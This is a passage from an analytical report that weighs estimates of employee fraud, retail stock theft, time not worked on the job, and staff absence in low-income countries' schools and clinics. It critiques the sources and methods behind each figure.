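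Some businesses may have kept quiet about embarrassing losses. Only six of the 533 asked how much fraudsters had taken declined to answer or said they didn't know, but a business that wanted to hide a fraud could have reported none. The senior people who answered may also have been unaware of smaller incidents, and the Home Office thinks businesses undervalued the staff time they spent on fraud.

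The survey also leaves out the UK's 4.07 million businesses without employees. If each lost as much as the average surveyed business, about £570 counting those that weren't victims, they would add £2.3 billion. They probably lose less, and none of that loss can be from employee fraud.

These corrections can compound. Suppose businesses detect a fifth of their losses and admit to half of what they detect, and suppose including the largest frauds would triple the result. The total would then be 30 times the survey's figure, or about £24 billion, which is 0.5 percent of turnover. The second and third adjustments are guesses, and the first uses a detection rate from a very different setting. But even this fairly generous calculation gives only a tenth of the claimed 5 percent.

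The UK result is also hard to reconcile with the American one, although both concern known losses. At the American rate of 1.06 percent of turnover, UK businesses would have lost £54 billion, 66 times what they reported. Company size does not seem to explain the gap, even though US public companies are much larger than most UK businesses. UK victims with 50 or more employees reported a mean cost of £4,890, whereas 1.06 percent of a £10 million turnover is £106,000.

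How each survey found its respondents is probably a better explanation. Invitations sent through anti-fraud and auditing associations reach companies that look hard for fraud and have found some, while a random sample includes many businesses that had little fraud and many that never looked. The true loss rate for a typical large company may lie between the two results, but neither survey shows where.

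### How much of the UK fraud involved staff

UK businesses attributed few of the frauds they described to employees. Two-thirds of victims didn't know who had committed their most recent fraud. Among the third who did, 47 percent blamed customers (real or fake), 25 percent other businesses, 17 percent suppliers and 6 percent employees, including former employees and people pretending to be employees. So about 2 percent of all victims blamed this last group for their latest fraud. About 1 percent of all businesses reported false expense claims by employees or suppliers.

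The unidentified fraudsters were probably outsiders in most cases, because employers can often trace a false expense claim or a diverted payment to someone on the payroll but usually can't trace the sender of a fraudulent email. Staff fraud is more common in businesses with more staff. Among medium and large businesses that knew who was responsible, 23 percent named employees.

The survey shows that employees commit few of the frauds businesses notice, but it doesn't establish what share of the money they take. Taking 2 percent of £812 million, or £16 million a year, is therefore not a sound way to estimate what employee fraud costs UK businesses. The question about perpetrators covered only the latest incident, and a failed phishing attempt counted as much as a payroll fraud that had gone on for years. Outsiders can send thousands of fake invoices, most of which cost the recipient nothing,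 while a dishonest finance manager may need only one opportunity to cause a large loss. Managers asked about fraud may also leave out a cashier stealing from the till or a warehouse worker stealing stock, both of which ACFE would count as occupational fraud.

### Audits that also come out near 5 percent

In the 2016 edition, ACFE supports its estimate by citing an independent review by Jim Gee and Mark Button, who found that many organizations' measurements of their own losses averaged 5.6 percent. Crowe's later figure is similar, at 5.85 percent. Both averages draw on audits of random samples, which are much better evidence than opinion.

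The agreement with ACFE's 5 percent is largely a coincidence, because the audits measure a share of spending, while ACFE asks about a share of revenue. In the example company with $10 million in revenue and $6 million in payments to suppliers, losing 5.6 percent of those payments would cost $336,000, or 3.4 percent of revenue.

More importantly, the audits count error and fraud by outsiders as well as fraud by employees. Suppose error caused half the losses in an audit, and outsiders committed half of the fraud. A loss rate of 5.6 percent would then include 2.8 percent for fraud, of which 1.4 percent would be fraud by employees. These proportions are invented, and we would need the real ones to estimate employee fraud from an audit.

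An average across audits also depends on what organizations choose to audit. They have more reason to audit a benefit program or type of payment that they already suspect of losing money, which may make the average too high for spending as a whole. However, audits miss well-hidden fraud, which lowers the average. An organization that needs its own loss rate would do better to audit a random sample of its payments than to use this average.

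### What a careful user can say

All of these figures include fraud by outsiders, or probably do, and they differ in whether they try to cover undetected fraud.

| Figure | How people arrived at it | Does it cover undetected fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of revenue | Fraud examiners' opinion of the typical organization (ACFE) | Yes, by guesswork |
| 2.5% of revenue | Respondents' opinion of the typical US public company (ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration) | Yes, by guesswork |
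| About 1.1% of revenue | Known losses at respondents' own US public companies (ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration) | No |
| 0.016% of turnover | Costs reported by a random sample of UK businesses (Shah and colleagues), divided by turnover | No |
| 5.6% to 5.85% of spending | Averages drawn from audits, with honest errors included (Gee and Button; Crowe) | In part |

Fraud examiners surveyed by ACFE think the typical organization loses 5 percent of its revenue to fraud. That figure is their opinion, so it is wrong to write that studies show employees steal 5 percent of revenue, or that ACFE calculated the figure from thousands of cases. Anyone who wants reported losses instead can cite the roughly 1 percent at US public companies, as long as they add that it covers all kinds of fraud and comes from a self-selected group.

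None of these sources gives a loss rate for fraud by employees alone. A baseline that needs a number could reasonably use a range from under 0.1 percent to about 1 percent of revenue, labeled as a judgment. The low end would cover employee fraud several times as large as all the fraud UK businesses reported. The high end counts all the fraud losses US public companies knew about, whoever committed the fraud, which leaves some room for employee fraud the companies never found. Occupational fraud includes stealing stock and padding expense claims, so a baseline that lists those losses separately should subtract them here to avoid counting them twice. Five percent is useful mainly for checking whether a conclusion would hold if the examiners were right and employees committed all the fraud.

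## Working out how much retail stock employees steal

Stock theft is one kind of employee fraud for which companies regularly measure a loss. Retailers track shrinkage, the gap between recorded and counted stock, which shows how much is missing but not why.

### How a retailer computes shrinkage

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the value of the stock at the last count.
2. Add deliveries and subtract sales to get the book stock, meaning what should be left.
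3. Count the stock and subtract the result from the book stock.
4. Divide the difference by sales over the same period.

Suppose a shop starts the year with goods priced at $2 million, receives goods priced at $10.1 million and sells $10 million worth. According to its books, $2.1 million worth should remain. If staff count only $1.94 million, shrinkage is $160,000, or 1.6 percent of sales. Retailers may value missing goods at either the selling price or what they paid the supplier, according to ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that studies stock losses. If this shop pays 60 cents for goods it sells at a dollar, the same loss at cost is $96,000, or 0.96 percent of sales.

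Stock counts contain mistakes, but many cancel out over time. If staff miss a pallet this year but count it next year, they overstate this year's shrinkage and understate next year's by the same amount. A retailer's total over several years is therefore fairly reliable.

No similar check corrects mistakes about what caused the losses. A missing $50 jacket lowers the count by $50 whether a cashier gave it to a friend, a shoplifter wore it out of the store, or the supplier packed one too few.

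### Where the 29 percent comes from

The usual source on the causes of shrinkage is an annual survey by the National Retail Federation (NRF), the largest US retail trade group. Richard Hollinger, who had surveyed employee theft with John Clark, ran it for many years at the University of Florida. The last edition to cover shrinkage is the *2023 Retail Security Survey* (2023), which draws on 177 retail brands that make up 22 percent of US retail sales. Average shrinkage in 2022 was 1.6 percent of sales, and the median was 1.4 percent. The average had stayed between 1.3 and 1.6 percent since 2016.

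Multiplying each cause's share by 1.6 percent gives its cost as a percentage of sales:

| Cause | Share of shrinkage | Percent of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 36% | 0.58 |
| Theft by employees | 29% | 0.46 |
| Process failures and errors | 27% | 0.43 |
| Unknown | 6% | 0.10 |
| Other | 1% | 0.02 |

Chain Store Age's *NRF* gives a more exact employee share of 28.85 percent, which still comes to 0.46 percent of sales. NRF put total shrinkage at $112.1 billion, so employees would account for about $32 billion of it.

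The shares are mostly informed guesses. NRF emailed senior loss-prevention and security executives and asked them what percentage of their losses came from each cause on a list. Some had evidence for part of the answer, such as completed investigations or records of damaged goods. But the executives assigned only 6 percent to "unknown", which is surprisingly little given that a stock count doesn't show why goods are missing. Brand Elverston, who has worked in retail asset protection for more than two decades, told Retail Dive that no retailer has detailed enough financial data on shrinkage to know how much each cause contributes. He called the survey's regular finding that theft makes up about 70 percent of shrinkage "inaccurate" and "heavily biased".

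Elverston also said that some major retailers skipped the questions about shrinkage levels because they don't publish those numbers. The percentages in NRF's breakdown of shrinkage rates are consistent with 53 answers, so perhaps only 53 companies gave a rate. Of the companies that did, 17 percent reported shrinkage below half a percent of sales, and 13 percent reported 3 percent or more.

Multiplying two averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a survey covers two equally large retailers. One loses 3 percent of sales to shrinkage and blames employees for 10 percent of that loss, while the other loses 0.2 percent and blames employees for 48 percent of it. The averages are 1.6 percent and 29 percent, as in the NRF survey, and multiplying them gives 0.46 percent. But employees took 0.3 percent of sales at one retailer and about 0.1 percent at the other, an average of 0.2 percent. NRF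 doesn't publish the individual answers needed to check whether its sample has this problem.

Besides stolen stock, NRF's employee category also includes stolen cash, fraudulent refunds, and thefts that outsiders commit with an employee's help. A baseline that lists cash theft separately would count some of the 0.46 percent twice.

### The withdrawn claim about organized crime

In April 2023 NRF published another report, produced with the risk-management firm K2, on organized retail crime (groups stealing goods to resell them). Axios' *NRF retraction of key retail theft claim fuels skeptics of issue's scale* (2023) quotes the report's central claim that "nearly half" of the $94.5 billion in inventory losses for 2021 was due to organized retail crime. NRF withdrew the claim that December, after Retail Dive found errors in the data.

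*Retail group forced to correct 'inaccurate' report* (D'Innocenzio, 2023) traces the mistake to testimony to the US Senate. In 2021 Ben Dugan, the president of a coalition of retailers and law enforcement, told senators that organized retail crime cost $45 billion a year. A K2 analyst compared that figure with NRF's $94.5 billion and inferred that organized crime caused nearly half the loss. NRF's David Johnston could not confirm where the $45 billion came from, but said NRF's 2016 survey had reported $45 billion of shrinkage from all causes. The reporter Daphne Howland told On the Media that she couldn't find any research behind Dugan's number either. His figure for one kind of theft by outsiders seems to have been an old total that also included clerical errors and theft by employees.

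The claim that organized groups took nearly half of the missing stock stood for more than seven months, though NRF's own survey should have raised doubts. For 2022, executives attributed only 36 percent of shrinkage to outsiders of every kind, including organized groups, and Retail Dive describes the levels for 2021 as much the same.

If NRF had doubled the total by mistake, retailers could have noticed by comparing it with their own counts. They had no such check on the claim about organized retail crime, for which NRF's corrected report gives no dollar estimate. They can't check the 29 percent employee share that way either. That figure didn't come from the same error, but a similar error in it could go unnoticed for years.

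### Keeping unexplained losses separate

Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, criticized this way of reporting losses years before the retraction. For a report commissioned by the Retail Industry Leaders Association, Beck (2016) interviewed 100 senior executives at ten retailers that together accounted for 27 percent of US retail sales. He concluded that the industry has no agreed definition of shrinkage, which makes surveys of it hard to use as benchmarks. ASIS International's *Redefining Loss* (2017) reports that some of the companies counted only unexplained gaps between expected and actual stock. Others added losses they could explain, such as damaged goods or expired food.

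The NRF survey has the same problem. In its 2022 data, 78 percent of respondents did not count goods lost in online sales as shrinkage, and 57 percent did not count losses in the supply chain. Suppose two shops each have sales of $10 million and lose goods worth $160,000, of which $60,000 is recorded as spoiled food. If the first shop counts the food as shrinkage and the second does not, they report shrinkage of 1.6 percent and 1.0 percent. Applying the 29 percent share to both would put employee theft at 0.46 percent of sales in the first shop and 0.29 percent in the second, even if their employees stole the same amount.

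Beck proposed replacing shrinkage with "total retail loss", a scheme with 33 categories covering stores, supply chains, online sales and head offices. According to a summary by GRA (2016), the scheme moves away from traditional categories, such as internal theft and vendor fraud, and the "guesstimates" attached to them. Beck separates known losses from unknown ones and divides the known losses into malicious and non-malicious. If an employee admits taking $500 worth of razor blades, the loss is known and malicious, but if the blades are just missing at the next count, it stays unknown.

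A retailer using this scheme can give a range for employee theft. Suppose the shop that lost $160,000 can prove that employees took $10,000 and that $60,000 was spoilage, but can't explain the other $90,000. Employees then stole between $10,000 and $100,000, or 0.1 to 1 percent of sales. The range is wide because the shop can't explain most of its loss, and more investigation would narrow it. But some retailers investigate more than others, so their known losses are still hard to compare.

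Some retailers already compare only what they can measure. Peacock's *UK Grocery sector reports a 33% increase in Unknown Loss (Shrink)* describes a benchmarking session for ten UK retailers with a combined turnover of £192 billion. They shared their losses as an index relative to 2018 and commented on the causes without putting percentages on them.

### What has replaced the NRF series

The National Retail Federation (NRF) stopped publishing shrinkage figures in 2024. A spokesperson told Retail Dive that a broad study of shrinkage was "no longer sufficient" for capturing the industry's main challenges. NRF's newer reports focus on theft by outsiders, fraud and violence. *The Impact of Retail Theft & Violence Report 2025* says that shoplifting incidents rose 18 percent between 2023 and 2024 at retailers that track them. It gives neither a shrinkage rate nor an amount for employee theft.

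*Retailers See Fraud Schemes Evolve as Shoplifting Declines, NRF Study Finds* (2026), the National Retail Federation's press release for the 2026 edition, reports that shoplifting incidents fell 12.4 percent in 2025. The press release and NRF's summary of the 2026 report don't give a shrinkage rate either. Changes in shoplifting incidents can't update an estimate of employee theft, so the 0.46 percent figure still describes 2022.

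*The 2026 Total Retail Loss Benchmark Report* (Appriss Retail, 2026) attributes $26 billion of $90 billion in shrinkage to employees, which is again 29 percent. Appriss sells software for detecting theft and return fraud, and it sponsored NRF's 2023 survey. It surveyed 1,020 shoppers and analyzed its clients' transactions, but it doesn't say it asked retailers what caused their losses. It lists NRF among its sources for shrinkage data from 2022 to 2025 and gives no separate source for the 29 percent.

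Appriss probably carried the share over from NRF. Other parts of the report also seem to use older data. It says shoplifting rose by double digits in the past year, which matches NRF's figures for 2024 but not the fall in 2025. Its breakdown has a line for organized retail crime but none for ordinary shoplifting, and the listed causes already add up to 100 percent. The $26 billion should therefore not count as independent support for NRF's estimate.

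The drop from NRF's $112.1 billion to Appriss's $90 billion also doesn't show that retailers are losing less. NRF multiplied its average rate of 1.6 percent by national retail sales, so $112.1 billion implies sales of about $7.0 trillion in 2022. Its 2025 report implies only about $5.2 trillion for 2024. NRF probably used a broader definition of retail for 2022, perhaps including car dealers and gas stations. With sales of $5.2 trillion, a rate of 0.46 percent would put employee theft at $24 billion instead of $32 billion.

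Earlier totals have the same problem. NRF estimated shrink at $61.7 billion for 2019 (Security Magazine, 2020, *Retail shrink totaled $61.7 billion in 2019*) and $90.8 billion for 2020 (Henriquez, 2022, *Retail security and loss prevention trends*), but the average rate was 1.6 percent in both years. Fagan (2024), in *Why retail’s $100 billion ‘shrink’ crisis may not be all about shoplifting*, wrote that losses had more than doubled in five years, but the rate rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 percent between 2018 and 2022. The rate is a better basis for a baseline than the dollar totals.

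### Counting caught employees and tracking items

The consulting firm Jack L. Hayes International collects records of caught employees each year from large US retailers. These records don't depend on guesses about missing stock. The 2022 sample covered 26 companies with 22,182 stores, according to ASIS International's *By the Numbers*. Security Management's *Hello Sweetheart* reports that these companies caught 44,834 dishonest employees, 18 percent more than in 2021, with an average theft of $1,136.93. The companies recovered more than $50 million.

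Multiplying the number of employees by the average theft gives $51 million, almost the same as the amount recovered. The "average theft" may therefore be the average recovery, which could be much less than the employee took. This average is also about half the $2,180 per investigation that NRF's respondents reported.

The Hayes figures come to about two caught employees and $2,300 per store. In NRF's sample, 0.46 percent of sales would be roughly $54,000 to $73,000 per store, depending on which national sales total NRF used. The samples differ, but if both are typical of large chains, the recorded thefts make up only 3 to 4 percent of the losses executives blame on employees. The chains may miss nearly all employee theft, or executives may blame employees for losses they didn't cause. The number of employees caught doesn't show which explanation is right, and it can rise even while theft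 falls if a retailer installs better cameras.

A shop that puts radio tags on individual items and scans them every night can learn that a particular coat disappeared on Tuesday, between the stockroom and the sales floor, instead of finding stock missing at the end of the year. In NRF's 2025 report, 24 percent of respondents had these tags in at least half of their stores, up from 16 percent in 2023. Two-thirds had them in no stores.

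A tag shows where an item was, but not why it left the store. A reader at the exit records the same thing whether a shoplifter takes a coat or a cashier lets a friend take it without paying. A torn-off tag or a missed scan can look like theft. Retailers are more likely to tag clothing than groceries, so results from tagged goods may not apply to a supermarket. A more direct test is to make theft harder for employees alone and see how far losses fall, as some restaurants have done with electronic monitoring.

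A reasonable central estimate is that employees steal stock worth 0.46 percent of sales across US retail, but the range should be wide because the causes of the losses are uncertain. If half of the losses executives blamed on employees had other causes, employee theft would be about 0.2 percent of sales. If employees instead took everything executives blamed on them, plus half of what executives assigned to outsiders and to unknown causes, they would have stolen 0.8 percent of sales, or 50 percent of shrinkage. These adjustments are judgments. The estimates apply only to businesses that sell goods from stock, since a law firm or a software company has far less merchandise to steal.

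## Measuring paid hours that are not worked

Even employers with little stock to steal pay for a lot of employee time. Claims about how much of that time employees waste range from half an hour a day to 80 percent of the day. Much of the difference comes from the measurement method. Time diaries give low figures, polls give high ones, and computer logs usually count clicks rather than minutes.

### Half an hour a day in time diaries

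The most careful figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which has run since 2003. Interviewers phone one randomly chosen person per household and go through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. They ask how long each activity lasted and, in most cases, where the person was. If someone was doing two things at once, they record only the main one. Because interviewers ask about a specific day and don't ask about wasted time, respondents don't have to guess what they do on a typical day or judge their own conduct.

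In *Not Working at Work* (2016), Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh analyzed 35,548 of these diaries from 2003 to 2012, all from employees who had spent part of the day at their workplace. On average, the employees spent 34 minutes a day there not working, including time spent eating. That was 6.9 percent of their 8 hours and 21 minutes at the workplace. Eating took 3.7 percent of their time there, leisure and exercise 2.2 percent, cleaning 0.5 percent and everything else 0.5 percent.

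About a third of the employees (33.7 percent) reported no non-work, and another 30.8 percent reported only eating. Those who reported any non-work averaged just over 50 minutes. But each person described only one day, so we can't conclude that a third of employees never stop working. If everyone took a break on two days out of three, a third of the diaries would still show no break.

About 1 percent of the sample reported doing no work while at the workplace. Each counts as 100 percent non-work, so together they contribute about one percentage point of the 6.9. The shortest stay in the data is about a minute, and some of these people may have dropped in on a day off.

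The diaries probably miss much private time. Respondents list an average of about 19 activities for the whole 24 hours, too few to include every two-minute look at a phone. Some people presumably don't want to tell a government interviewer that they spent the afternoon shopping online. Errands away from the workplace aren't counted either. On the other hand, Burda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the employer paid for a break, so lunch in the canteen counts as non-work even if the employee has clocked out and isn't being paid.

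Non-work also varies by job. About 71 percent of hourly employees reported some, compared with 60 percent of salaried ones. Managers reported less than people in almost every other occupation, with other characteristics held constant. The figure for an employer with mostly salaried professionals is probably somewhat below the 6.9 percent average.

Later diaries give a similar result. Quartz's *All the ways Americans waste time at work* reports that from 2013 to 2017 people spent 92.3 percent of their time at work doing their job and 7.7 percent on other things. About half of that 7.7 percent was eating and drinking, and 22 percent of it was work for a different job. The rest, about 2 percent of time at work, was socializing, private internet use, cigarette breaks and the like. The small rise from 6.9 percent may only mean that the two analyses counted different people or activities.

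Working from home is harder to measure this way. In 2025, 35 percent of employed people did at least some of their work at home on the days they worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone watching television at home might be shirking or might have finished work for the day. *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time?* (Pabilonia and Vernon, 2025) therefore compares how long people worked. On workdays in 2023–24, men working entirely from home did 18 minutes less paid work than men working on-site, while women did about the same amount in both places.

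Remote and on-site employees averaged similar amounts of paid work across all days of the week. Before the pandemic, remote employees had worked 0.7 to 0.9 hours less per day. Screen time was highest on days at home, but people also saved about 55 minutes of commuting on those days, so the extra television did not necessarily come out of working hours.

### Two hours a day in polls

People who answer polls admit to much more. In 2005 AOL and the pay-data company Salary.com asked visitors to AOL's job-search site how much time they wasted in an average eight-hour workday. The average answer was 2.09 hours, or 26 percent of the day, not counting lunch. Amble (2005), in *Americans spend two hours a day dossing*, covered the poll that July. The American Management Association's *New Survey Shows Time's a Wastin'* (2019) is dated 2019 but presents the same 2005 results.

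The 10,044 respondents were not a random sample. People who visit a job-search site may be more bored or unhappy at work than most. The results by age also don't fit the overall average of 2.09 hours. The averages rose with each younger group, from 0.50 hours for people born between 1930 and 1949 to 1.95 for those born between 1980 and 1985. Since every group averaged less than 2.09, either teenagers and people who gave no age raised the overall average a lot, or one of the figures is wrong.

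The poll is also the source of a claim that wasted time costs US employers $759 billion a year. Human resources managers in a follow-up survey said they expected employees to waste about an hour a day on top of lunch, and Salary.com's Bill Coleman said salaries already allowed for some slacking off. The $759 billion therefore covers only the time beyond that hour, about 14 percent of the workday. Counting all 2.09 hours would nearly double the figure. But if the diaries are right, the average employee wastes less than the hour managers expected, so the same calculation would put the average excess at zero.

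Estimates of break time can differ several times over depending on how a survey words the question. PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Are Fitting In More Break Time Than They Think* describes a poll of 1,241 desk workers by the game site Solitaired. They reported an average of 42 minutes of breaks a day when asked for a total, but their answers added up to 2.7 hours when they went through a list of activities. Both figures are self-reported, although PLANSPONSOR describes the 2.7 hours as what employees "actually take". A list helps people remember their breaks, but it can also lead them to count the same ten minutes twice, once for texting and once for listening to music. The 42-minute figure is close to the 34 minutes found in the diaries.

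### How "time on the internet" became "work time"

The most extreme figure in circulation is that employees spend 60 to 80 percent of their work time cyberloafing, meaning using the internet for private purposes during paid hours. The figure originally referred only to the time people spend online at work. In K-State Today's *All play, no work* (2013), Kansas State University said that 60 to 80 percent of that time goes to private matters, but gave no source for the figure. The announcement was about *The effects of sanctions and stigmas on cyberloafing* (Ugrin and Pearson, 2013), which surveyed office workers and students to find out whether policies and punishments deter the habit.

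*Cyberloafing*, an article on Recruiter.com, reports that CBS St. Louis ran a headline about Americans spending up to 80 percent of "Work Time" cyberloafing, and later changed the phrase to "Internet Work Time". *Cyberloafing Unplugged*, a business-school article in INSEAD Knowledge, still omits that qualifier and says only that one study put the time employees spend cyberloafing as high as 60 to 80 percent.

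The missing words make a large difference. Suppose an employee spends one hour of an eight-hour day online. Under the original wording, 36 to 48 minutes of that hour is private use, or 7.5 to 10 percent of the day. Under the later wording, the employee wastes between 4 hours 48 minutes and 6 hours 24 minutes. The two claims mean the same thing only for someone who is online all day, and in that case the original is just as hard to believe. A more common estimate is one to two hours of cyberloafing per workday, which the University of Alabama's *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (2024) attributes to researchers.

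### What computer logs show

Logs do not depend on people's memory. Glassman, Prosch and Shao (2015), in *To monitor or not to monitor*, obtained the web logs of a mid-sized company in the western United States with food-processing plants, farm-chemical outlets and a corporate office. The logs cover 275 accounts over 180 days in 2011 and contain more than 34 million requests for web content. The researchers analyzed 202 accounts after removing automated ones and a few users with unusual traffic.

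The company's filter sorted websites into four groups:

- It always allowed sites and internal systems that the company had listed as work-related.
- It always blocked sites that the company considered unproductive or harmful.
- For sites that might be either, such as shopping and travel, it asked the employee to confirm that the visit was for work.
- It allowed known leisure sites, such as sports, for up to 90 minutes a day.

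The average user made about 73,670 requests to the work-related list and 5,880 other requests, so at most 7.4 percent of this traffic was private. But employees had confirmed 1,356 of those 5,880 as work, and the filter blocked 2,542. Only 915, or about 1 percent of all requests, were leisure visits that employees made on their private allowance.

Those percentages don't measure shares of working time. The company ran most of its business software through the web, so an hour of ordinary work could produce hundreds of requests, while an hour of reading about football might produce a few dozen. The 915 leisure visits come to about seven per working day. The average employee spent about 70 minutes a day on leisure sites if each visit used a full ten-minute slot of the allowance, but perhaps only a few minutes if each visit was a single page.

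A few heavy users probably account for much of the leisure traffic, since the standard deviation was nearly four times the mean. The filter was running throughout, and internet monitoring may itself reduce cyberloafing, so a company without a filter could see more. Company logs also miss what employees do on their own phones over a mobile network.

Even with perfect logs, deciding which visits are private is hard. Shopping was the category that employees most often said was for work, followed by travel, and the same two categories led the list when employees admitted a visit was not for work. An office manager comparing desk prices leaves much the same trace as a colleague comparing sofa prices, so Glassman and colleagues had to rely on employees' own answers to tell work visits from private ones.

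The company's 90-minute allowance consisted of a 50-minute lunch and four ten-minute breaks. The breaks alone total 40 minutes, more than the 34 minutes of non-work, meals included, in the average diary. If every employee spent the full allowance reading sports news, nobody would be breaking a rule, but an analyst who labels every visit to a sports site in the logs as cyberloafing would report a large loss.

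### Why lost time is not lost output

An idle hour costs the employer an hour's pay, but output may fall by much less than an hour's worth. One reason is that people get tired. Glassman and colleagues cite research finding that short breaks restore attention, and that employees who take them are more productive than those who don't. A ten-minute break makes up for the lost work if the employee then gets a little over 8 percent more done in the next two hours. Some breaks surely do this, but we can't tell how many from any of the diaries or logs.

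Some employees are idle because their employer doesn't give them enough work. Brodsky and Amabile (2018), in *The downside of downtime*, surveyed a nationally representative sample and found that involuntary idle time occurs frequently in every occupational category. In the AOL and Salary.com poll, too little work was the most common excuse for wasting time, given by 33 percent. A hotel receptionist may have nothing to do for an hour at 3 a.m., but the hotel is paying for someone to be there in case a guest arrives, so it would be wrong to count that hour as shirking.

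Employers may also keep staff on when business is slow because hiring and training replacements later would cost more. Burda and colleagues found some support for this. When local unemployment was higher, fewer employees reported any non-work, but those who did reported more of it, so non-work rose slightly overall. They note that their data can't distinguish this explanation from another, in which fear of losing a job stops most people from loafing and only those who enjoy it most carry on.

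Employees also make up work later. Pabilonia and Vernon found that on days when men worked both on-site and at home, they did half an hour more paid work than on purely on-site days and finished about two hours later. These were about 11 percent of men's workdays in 2023–24, so the extra half hour averages about three minutes a day across all their workdays. Some of it was probably additional work rather than making up for time not worked earlier. Either way, it adds no cost for the employer if the employee is salaried.

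### What the corrections do to the 6.9 percent

The table applies each correction separately. The first three use the diary data. The others depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong, such as that a lack of work accounts for a third of idle time because a third of poll respondents blamed it.

| Correction | 6.9 percent becomes |
|---|---|
| Leave out eating | 3.2 percent |
| Leave out cleaning | 6.4 percent |
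| Leave out people who reported no work all day | About 5.9 percent |
| Assume a lack of work explains a third of non-meal time | About 5.8 percent |
| Subtract three minutes a day for work made up at home | About 6.2 percent |
| Assume people hid as much non-meal time as they reported | About 10 percent |

The largest adjustment is for eating. Employers expect people to eat, and many don't pay for the lunch break, so the 3.2 percent that excludes eating is a better starting point for a baseline than the 6.9 percent that includes it. If none of the eating time is paid, 3.2 percent of time at the workplace is 3.3 percent of paid hours. Subtracting a third for lack of work and three minutes for work made up at home lowers the 3.2 percent to just under 1.5. Doubling the 3.2 percent instead, in case people reported only half of their private time, gives a little over 6.

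A reasonable central estimate is therefore that employees spend 3 percent of paid hours on private activities other than meals, with a range from 1.5 to 6 percent. Both ends of the range are judgments. Converting any of these numbers into a share of national income also requires an assumption about what employees would have produced in the lost time. Someone who prefers the polls could argue for 14 percent, the excess over what managers expected in 2005, but would have to explain why visitors to a job-search site are a better guide than a random sample.

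The estimate covers only time when people stopped working. An employee who spends all day on a two-hour report would record a full day of work in a time diary. In Clark and Hollinger's survey, between 11 and 16 percent of staff in each industry admitted to slow or sloppy work. If one employee in eight worked at 80 percent of normal speed all year, the employer would lose 2.5 percent of its working time, which is nearly as much as the central estimate and would not appear in time diaries or web logs.

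## Measuring absence among teachers and health workers in low-income countries

Time diaries of the working day leave out employees who don't come to work. The most thorough measurements of absence come from public schools and clinics in low-income countries, where researchers make unannounced visits and check who is there. They have often found between a fifth and a half of the staff absent. By comparison, American employees seem to spend about 3 percent of paid hours on private activities at work. Hardly any of the absent teachers and health workers lost their jobs, and many lost no pay, which probably explains much of the difference.

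### How an unannounced visit works

The World Bank runs a large program of such visits in African schools and health facilities, called the Service Delivery Indicators. The World Bank's *The Quality of Health and Education Systems Across Africa* describes the procedure for schools:

1. Surveyors announce a first visit and randomly pick up to 10 teachers from the school's roster, leaving out volunteers and part-timers.
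2. They come back later without warning and look for those same teachers.
3. They count a teacher as present if they find the teacher anywhere on the school premises.
4. They separately record who is in a classroom during scheduled teaching hours.

The school absence rate is the share of selected teachers who are missing at the second visit. Surveyors use the same method for health workers, again selecting up to 10 per facility.

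Attendance registers are much less reliable. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) describes health workers in the Indian state of Karnataka who return after several days away and sign the register for the days they missed. A supervisor can catch this only by inspecting the register while they are gone, and even then a colleague may say they are out in the field. Before the researchers' experiment began, doctors at Karnataka's primary health centers were present at only 36 percent of unannounced visits, but they rarely took formal leave, so leave records would miss most of their absence.

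A single visit, like a one-day time diary, can't show whether everyone is absent now and then or a few people are absent all the time, but repeated visits can. For *Incentives Work* (2011), Duflo, Hanna and Ryan had someone check one-teacher schools in the Indian state of Rajasthan about once a month. In the schools that carried on as usual, every teacher was absent for at least one of the 25 checks, but almost a quarter were absent more than half the time.

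Visits also record lateness as absence. Someone who arrives two hours late every day for a seven-and-a-half-hour shift will be missing from 27 percent of visits made at random times during the shift. That is the correct share of hours lost, even though the person never skips a day.

Staff who expect another visit might attend more, which would make the measured absence rate too low. To test this, Dhaliwal and Hanna visited a randomly chosen half of their health centers less often. They found no significant difference in attendance.

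### Absence rates in Asia, Latin America and Africa

The best-known international comparison is *Missing in Action* by Chaudhury, Hammer and colleagues (2006). Their teams made surprise visits to primary schools and clinics in Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda. On average across the six countries, 19 percent of teachers and 35 percent of health workers were absent. Teacher absence ranged from 11 percent in Peru to 27 percent in Uganda. In India, a quarter of government teachers were absent, and about half were teaching when the visitors arrived.

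Workers were almost never dismissed for absence. In nearly 3,000 Indian government schools, only one head teacher reported that a teacher had been dismissed for repeated absence.

India spent heavily on its schools in the following years, but absence fell only a little. In *The fiscal cost of weak governance*, Muralidharan, Das and colleagues (2017) found 23.6 percent of teachers absent in a nationally representative sample of schools in 1,297 villages. They estimate that India pays $1.5 billion a year in salaries for unauthorized absence.

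In the African surveys, the absence rate depends heavily on whether teachers are counted as absent from school or from class. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites unannounced visits to 1,600 schools in seven countries, with 16,543 teachers on their rosters. 23 percent of the teachers were absent from school, and 42 percent were absent from class. If the second figure includes everyone in the first, as it should, about a quarter of the teachers at school were not in their classrooms, and an employer who checked only school attendance would miss nearly half of the absences from class.

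Some governments have responded to these surveys. Mozambique started a national campaign against teacher absence after its 2014 results, according to the World Bank's *Service Delivery Indicators*. The World Bank's *Education Service Delivery in Mozambique* describes a later second round of the survey. But comparing the two rounds can't separate the campaign's effect from other changes in the same years. To isolate a policy's effect, researchers need to compare schools or clinics that have the policy with others that don't.

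### How much absence is authorized

An absent employee is not necessarily shirking. Teachers fall ill, attend training and collect supplies, and nurses run vaccination drives in villages. In a UNICEF survey of over 1,500 teachers in 11 Central and West African countries, health problems were among the main reasons teachers gave for lost teaching time. A teacher who is at school but not in class may be meeting a parent or doing paperwork for the head teacher.

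Suppose a school year has 200 days, and a typical teacher takes 10 days of permitted leave and spends 6 on official duties elsewhere. Visitors would then find 8 percent of teachers absent even if nobody broke a rule. If they find 24 percent absent, the other 16 percent are absent without permission. Using the full 24 percent as a measure of misconduct would overstate it by half.

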